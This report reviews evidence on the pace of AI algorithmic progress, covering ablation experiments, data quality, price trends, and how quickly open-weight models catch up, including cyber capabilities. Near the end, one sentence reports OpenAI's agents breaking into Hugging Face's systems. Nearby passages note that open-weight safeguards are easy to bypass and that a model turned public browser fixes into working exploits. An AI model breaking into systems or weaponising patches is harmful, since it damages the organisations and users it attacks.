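Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, contains no estimate of the overall rate newer than Ho's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses a pre-training rate estimated from models from 2012 to 2023.

The newer "Secret Sauce" paper tests an assumption behind the rates by addressing Whitfill's objection that developers in the same year do not have equally good methods. Its regression includes separate terms for each developer and for each period, so it can distinguish one company's advantage from progress they all share. It leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use to answer.

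Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that strong models reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. They found that this boundary was much more stable than an efficiency gain of 10 times a year would suggest. When they fitted it to earlier models and checked it against later ones, the share of later models that fell within the boundary was less than two percentage points off the expected share on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, the boundary kept advancing.

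If the compute needed for those four benchmarks had fallen tenfold a year, many later models should have beaten the old boundary, unless scores were already near their ceiling. The result is therefore evidence against applying a single fast rate to every task. It does not refute Scher's estimate, because a few exceptionally efficient models can determine his trend without moving a boundary that describes strong models in general. The advance in mathematics is also consistent with Ho and Berg's findings on reasoning.

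*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects to the equation itself. A fixed k implies that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and the paper argues that the evidence shows otherwise. In its extreme example, capability grows in proportion to the quality of algorithms, but only until that quality equals training compute, measured on the same scale. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. If compute and algorithms grew together, a researcher would measure rapid algorithmic progress, but much of it would stop if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k may change as methods improve, but they had too few models at different scales to test this.

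## Experiments that retrain models to isolate each improvement

Researchers can directly test whether a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale by training models of several sizes with and without it. However, they can only afford to do this with models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Removing one component at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In each experiment, called an ablation, they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older version and retrained the model. They tried several learning rates (settings for the size of each training adjustment) for every model, then compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

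| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms signals inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token is in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Keeps signals within a steady range | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | Older schedules to cosine | under 1.05 |
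| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust each weight | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Most of these gains are small, and they depend on how well the older method is tuned. SGD did very badly when the team processed more than 128 pieces of text at a time. With 64 at a time, and other settings from recent research, it came within a factor of 1.67 of its successor. Papers that introduce a method may tune the old one less carefully, and Gundlach and colleagues found that such papers reported much larger gains than later comparisons did.

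### Why the single gains don't multiply

Estimates of total progress often multiply the gains from separate methods. To test whether this is accurate, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with an older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from each change predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design it replaced. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

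The team's explanation is that an old component does worse in a modern model than among the components it was designed to work with. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. If so, removing components one at a time would exaggerate the importance of each.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The predicted and measured gains from moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer are both about 6, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later changes. Curves fitted to many training runs give those changes a combined gain of 1.33. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

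### A gap that widens with compute

A total gain of 7.9 is tiny compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published results. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether the gains were larger in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on ordinary web text, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. In the revised paper, the laws are:

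LSTM: L − E ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − E ∝ C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, E is the part of it that scaling can't remove, and C is training compute. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, and six such increases multiply it by about 200.

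The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement. Researchers invented it in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers trained larger models, which is why the paper attributes much of the measured progress to growing compute budgets.

Most other changes didn't have this effect. The modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, as did Transformers trained with the old and new optimisers, so the savings from those changes stayed roughly constant over the range tested. Earlier research on exponents is mixed. The team cites a study of speech models that also found a larger exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, but a study of translation found little difference between several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

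### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large improvement that depends on scale was a corrected rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data. The rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many training tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, the model would grow more than tenfold and the data less than tenfold, so the imbalance would worsen with every increase in scale.

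Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change instead of training models to measure it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge above that. The first version of the *Origin* paper estimated that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for a typical notable model of 2023 and almost 10 for one of 2025.

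### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines these results to reconstruct total progress from 2012 to 2023. It adds a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The paper's revised text puts the total gain at 3,360-fold, while the first version and the 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, put it at 6,930-fold. The lower total reduces the average yearly gain over the 11 years only slightly, from 2.23-fold to 2.09-fold.

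In the first version, the total depends heavily on the Transformer. The total is a factor of 725 for the change from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, multiplied by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else. According to the ICML abstract, scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Even the revised figure is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate, but this is weak confirmation because the older estimate's interval was so wide that a total in the hundreds would also have been compatible with it. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), noted that the first reconstruction matched the old estimate suspiciously well, since it left out improvements that should have contributed, such as methods for handling long texts. The revised total leaves a larger gap that those improvements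 could explain.

The total also depends on the size of the training run. The team took this size from a trend line for notable models, which gives 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023 and about 2 × 10²³ for 2025. The largest runs of 2025 used hundreds of times more compute than the trend line gives for that year. If the fitted curves hold at that scale, the Transformer's advantage in those runs would be roughly ten times as large.

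In small runs, the same methods save much less compute. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate that, from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for growing training runs and about every 13 months for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 13-month figure may be too short, because it assumes a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the *Origin* paper's discussion gave about 20-fold at that scale.

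Scale dependence weakens the argument that algorithmic progress creates risk by quickly bringing capabilities within reach of people with small budgets. If most of the gain appears only in large runs, the largest developers benefit most. Scale dependence also makes important inventions harder to recognise, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a large run may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test.

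### The choice of reference model

When improvements depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all have the same design, each using more compute than the last.

Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so efficiency measured against those doesn't grow. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who already trains Transformers can't expect to become 63% more efficient next year, because that figure reflects the growing gap with LSTMs.

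The estimate of zero efficiency growth against dense Transformers assumes that mixture-of-experts models save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Forethought disputes this, citing two studies in which the saving grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, efficiency would also grow against dense Transformers, though not necessarily by 63% a year. Measured progress would still depend on the reference model, and scale-dependent improvements would be even more important.

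### Small models and long extrapolations

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions of the paper reporting them cover runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. Even the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude.

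A small error in an exponent has a large effect when compute increases 100,000-fold. With the published exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes about 87 times as large. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the advantage would become only about 16 times as large.

Better tuning could produce such a change. The machine-learning community spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little research on scaling LSTMs. The team gave both designs the same resources for tuning learning rates, but acknowledged that a more thorough search might improve the LSTM's scaling. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so methods designed for long documents would show little benefit.

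Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data quality, and their study excludes post-training, including the training that produced reasoning models. They also measured only FLOP, although some of the methods they tested are valuable mainly because they make training more stable.

### A test with larger models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran a similar test with somewhat larger models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They began with a version of GPT-2, added newer methods, and trained every model for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the original model needed to reach a given loss by the number the new model needed to reach the same loss.

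| Method added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods simplify attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored information, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. Both reduced efficiency in the smaller model and had little effect in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that such methods become useful at scale. They classify the first three methods as "compute-independent" because those methods help at both sizes.

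Their results support these labels only weakly. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it did depend on scale. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the original, which by the team's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

The combined gain from the first three methods is close to the product of their separate gains. The product is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, and the measured gains are 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added new components to an old model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Sanderson and colleagues also give a much larger gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, but it comes from published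 translation results, and they didn't train an older network to check it.

Counting FLOP can miss improvements that make training faster. FlashAttention saved no compute in the larger model, but it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 because it performs the same calculation with fewer slow transfers to and from the chip's memory.

### A competition with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, provides a longer history of small improvements. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible, all using the same training data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. They document each record, so others can see what changed.

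In 2026, a member of Gundlach's team analysed these records and estimated that FLOP efficiency had grown about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 came out in 2019, or roughly 30-fold in total. Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from using fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed only about a factor of 1.1, although the starting code was already well optimised.

The yearly rate assumes that the starting code represents 2019 technology. Spread over the competition's roughly two years, the same total would be more than a fivefold gain each year. Contestants can also find tricks that help only with this model size or this target. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun implies about a sevenfold gain, while the *Origin* experiments predict less than threefold. The speedrun may therefore overstate how much ordinary training has improved, or the experiments may have missed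 useful methods.

### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Comparisons of training cost reflect improvements in hardware and data as well as algorithms. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his nanochat project could match GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving roughly every nine months.

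Byrnes suggested how this drop might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess, drawing partly on the *Origin* paper |
| Software fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

Byrnes chose these factors to show how his view could fit the total, so their product of exactly 600 isn't evidence for them. Many other combinations would also fit. For example, if better algorithms contributed a factor of 10, better data would need to contribute a factor of only 4. Byrnes says he is not an expert and did not check the details.

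His breakdown still shows why the whole 600-fold drop shouldn't be treated as algorithmic progress. Excluding hardware improvements, the drop is about 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. His factor of 5 for learning algorithms is only about 1.26 times a year, well below the speedrun's 1.6. He also argues that fitting software to hardware can't produce unlimited gains, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

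### How much of the progress comes from data?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though he considers their design and training set-up practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that more closely match the tasks used to test models. Llama 2's training data were mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic (AI-generated) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites developers' spending on data, putting the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each.

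Millidge based this on experience and offered no detailed measurements. He proposed testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, about ten times the compute of the largest runs in the *Origin* study. It combined seven model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

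At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching training recipes between the same years gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore contributed about two-thirds of the progress. Together, the changes improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year (one-standard-deviation interval 1.49 to 1.65).

Multiplying the separate gains would give a total of about 44-fold, but the joint rate of 1.57 times a year gives only about 15-fold over six years. The researchers describe the effects of recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding an effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply when converted into compute, so separate gains can exaggerate the combined saving, as they can with the components of a Transformer.

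The experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models on this kind of test, although the result depends on the datasets chosen for each year. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests mostly reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. Tests of programming might have ranked the datasets differently. The researchers also say their error bars understate the uncertainty about the recipes because they did only limited tuning.

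The advantage of carefully selected data may shrink at larger scales. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. Large models can learn from a wider range of text and need far more of it, so strict filtering could force the developer to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful when compute was high enough. The *Origin* paper cites a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset but found that most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

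Some apparent progress in data also comes from using data better. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test with less than a third of the tokens he believes OpenAI used. However, OpenAI probably trained on a smaller dataset many times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. The analyst of the speedrun records estimates that better text alone, with dataset size held fixed, was worth a factor of only about 2 to 4.

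The findings about data and about the Transformer are compatible because each experiment left out the other's largest factor. The dataset experiment started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so its factor of 3.7 for model recipes excludes the most important change in the *Origin* study. *Origin* kept the data fixed and measured loss on ordinary text. The estimate it was trying to reconstruct also used loss, which may barely improve when data are chosen to raise test scores, so the small part of the estimate left unexplained isn't evidence that data matter little.

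Better data may have mattered more to recent progress than to progress over the longer term. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But much of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, expert-written examples and synthetic data, which none of the retraining experiments tested.

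## Prices and the delay before other developers catch up

Retraining experiments show how much compute a method saves for a team that already has it. The prices and release dates of deployed models are better evidence of how soon everyone else benefits, although both also reflect business decisions.

### From prices to algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of running the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens gains nothing if it needs many more of them. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For the main results, the team dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted this formula to the rest:

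ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The variable t is time, so β₂ is the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score.

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower profits. To limit the effect of profits, the team looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. The team then divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals:

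| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms. The exact size of the hardware correction matters little. They treat Epoch AI's 30% trend as a yearly fall in cost and divide by 1.43, but the title of Epoch AI's analysis describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and give about 3.5. The choice of models matters much more. When they included every open-weight model, and not only those with the best combination of score and price, the corrected factor for GPQA Diamond was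 0.85, which means no measurable progress.

The factor of 3 also measures the cost of running a model, which can fall while the cost of training rises. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which wastes training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in these models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The factor of 3 for running costs may therefore match the older estimate of 3 for pre-training only by coincidence.

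Old capabilities have become cheaper, but the newest are still expensive. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Why the price estimates disagree

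Other estimates of the price trend include both much higher and much lower rates. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks was falling 13-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token fell much more slowly between January 2025 and July 2026, by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of only 1.7. Zhu used a hedonic index, a method that economists developed for products such as computers. It relates each model's price to its capability and estimates how much the price of a given capability changes from month to month. An index that followed each model's own price fell only 7% a year, because developers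 rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study tracks. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones that few careful buyers would choose. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, and Gundlach and colleagues track the models with the best combination of price and score. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a high level of capability, the price per token fell about 2.3-fold a year. That decline is still slower than the other estimates, but it covers a later period, and Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026.

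The capability scale also affects the result. Zhu tested ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs of possible contamination in six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that ignores errors in the capability scores. A price index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models, which benchmarks measure far less reliably than the ranking.

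Price per token and price per completed task can move in opposite directions. If the price per token halves while a model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Zhu reported a result for the price per task in the August version but withdrew it in the November version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. The data also can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

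For someone who wants one dangerous capability, the price of the cheapest way to get it matters more than the average price. The evidence suggests that this price fell severalfold a year up to late 2025. It is less clear whether it kept falling that fast in 2026.

### Two developers with different budgets

Lower training costs help small developers and large ones at the same time. Pilz and colleagues express this in a simple model:

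performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

When a developer invests i dollars, the function fₕ gives the number of operations the money buys at current hardware prices, and fₐ gives the performance those operations achieve with current algorithms. Both functions improve over time.

Suppose that one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and another can spend $10 million. Some capability costs $1 billion to train today, and better hardware and algorithms together cut that cost fourfold each year. The falling cost in the second column is the access effect. The last two columns show the performance effect by converting each budget into what the same training would have cost at the start:

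| Year | Cost of the capability | Smaller budget, in year-0 terms | Larger budget, in year-0 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $250 million | $40 million | $4 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $160 million | $16 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | $640 million | $64 billion |
| 4 | $4 million | $2.6 billion | $256 billion |

The smaller developer can afford the capability after about 3.3 years. By then, the larger one can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so it still leads by a factor of 100. The delay is the logarithm of the ratio between the budgets divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cost falls each year. A tenfold yearly fall would shorten it to two years. If the larger developer tripled its budget every year while the smaller one's stayed the same, the delay for a model trained in year 2 would be 4.9 years. The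 retraining experiments suggest that some gains appear only at large scale, which would also lengthen the delay.

The larger developer's advantage is worth less once performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that already recognises all of its commands and so gains nothing from a better model. Smaller developers then catch up because the leader cannot improve any further. But in direct contests such as financial trading, even a slight lead can remain valuable.

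The model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, so it greatly overstates the delay for most users. Once any developer publishes the weights of a capable model, everyone else can use it without paying to train their own. The time until the weights are published is easier to observe than the time until a small developer can afford its own training run.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

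Epoch AI estimated this delay for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its capabilities index. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average delay was four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a delay of three months.

The test for catching up is generous. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher lengthens the delay to six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since at the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, a gain of that size takes nearly seven months.

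*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

Epoch AI warns that both versions of its estimate may understate the delay. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the estimate leaves those models out.

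Even a six-month delay is shorter than the efficiency estimates imply. In the data for this study, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, and their intervals overlap widely. Epoch AI's rough estimates put Kimi's training compute at about an eleventh of GPT-5's. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, closing that gap would take about a year. Even at Scher's rate of 60-fold a year, it would take seven months. Errors in the compute estimates, training for the benchmarks, and help from existing models could each explain some of the difference.

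The delay varies by task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open-weight models will stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and computers can check the answers.

### Cyber capabilities

Coding skill is also useful for attacking computer systems. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short, narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, which require longer sequences of steps, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The delay was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight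 models.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, also matched older closed systems in these tests. Both models were much cheaper to run than the closed systems. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still placed it well below the best closed American models.

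The narrowing may not have lasted. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the delay at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. The index combines tests that differ from AISI's, so the two results do not establish that the gap widened again.

An average delay also doesn't show how much capability open-weight models gain when they catch up. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A delay of four to seven months would put open-weight models at that level between August and November.

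### Frontier scores on a home computer

Large open-weight models need expensive servers, so publishing the weights doesn't immediately make their capabilities available on home computers. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, fits the same pattern. It scored 144.9 on the index, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, and below OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

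This comparison is only a rough check. The score has a 90% interval of 141 to 151 and is for the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers. A compressed copy on a home computer may do worse and would be slower on long tasks. People with one graphics card also can't run thousands of copies at once, as a large company can.

### Distillation and the DeepSeek case

Distillation shortens the delay because the follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. The follower only needs to buy or collect these outputs, and doesn't need the leader's weights or methods. Worked solutions are especially useful because they show the student model how to reach answers it would rarely have found through trial and error.

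A distilled model's training compute overstates algorithmic progress because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, the model it learned from. If one company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and another distils it into an equally capable one with 10²⁴, a list of models and their training compute would show a tenfold gain in efficiency. A developer with no teacher would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train both models.

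The best-known case of rapid catch-up is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Zhu's price index had one of its two largest monthly drops in February 2025, and R1's arrival accounts for about a third of that drop.

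A thirtieth of the cost does not mean a thirtieth of the training compute. What users pay also depends on profit margins and on how cheaply the model runs, and there is no good public estimate of o1's training compute. Epoch AI does have estimates for DeepSeek's models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model of similar capability to R1:

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
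| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet about three months later with roughly an eighth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold, far above any serious estimate, so the difference must reflect something besides general progress in algorithms. Anthropic may have used more compute than it needed, and the compute estimates may be wrong. If DeepSeek's training data included answers from stronger models, the table also leaves out the compute used to produce them. The compute figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

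DeepSeek's own models give a cleaner comparison because they come from one company. Between V3 and V3.2, their score rose by 13 points in just under a year, close to the pace of the frontier, while recorded training compute grew by only about a quarter. Much of the gain came from the change to reasoning, which also makes each answer more expensive.

### How much time defenders have

An open-weight model catches up four to seven months after a leading company releases its model, and nobody can monitor how the open-weight model is used. If the company notices a dangerous new capability immediately, defenders can prepare during those months and the time before the release. Within about a year of the first release, the capability may run on a home computer.

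The usable time is shorter if the developer discovers the capability late. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. If someone stole the weights, there would be no delay. The developer can refuse requests and block users while a model is available only through its service. According to The Decoder, the safeguards of open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

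Keeping a model private lengthens the delay because it postpones the first public access and prevents other developers from distilling the model (training their own models on its outputs). Secrecy about methods is less effective when other developers can learn from outputs. Releasing a model but hiding its reasoning, or limiting how many answers a customer can collect, also lengthens the delay, but by less than keeping the model private.

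Whether several months are enough depends on how long a defence takes to reach the people who need it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update that contained them. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner, but hospitals and other organisations that update their systems slowly have fewer options.

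Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

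Pilz and colleagues think leading companies could help with defence even near a performance ceiling, when their models are no longer much better than their competitors', because they would still have the computing power to run many more copies. In biology, the months between the first discovery and wide access may be too few to design a treatment, let alone test it and manufacture enough.

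## Measurements and judgements from inside AI laboratories

Prices and release dates are public, but only the AI companies know how much compute they used, which methods they adopted and which experiments failed, and they disclose little of this. Most of what they publish is estimates by senior staff and measures of how much work AI does inside the company. Outsiders can check only a small part of it.

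### Amodei's estimate of 4 times a year

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. He attributed it to many "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 lets a company reach the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. Two medium multipliers or eight small ones would be enough for a fourfold gain in a year if their effects multiplied in full, but in the retraining experiments they often did not.

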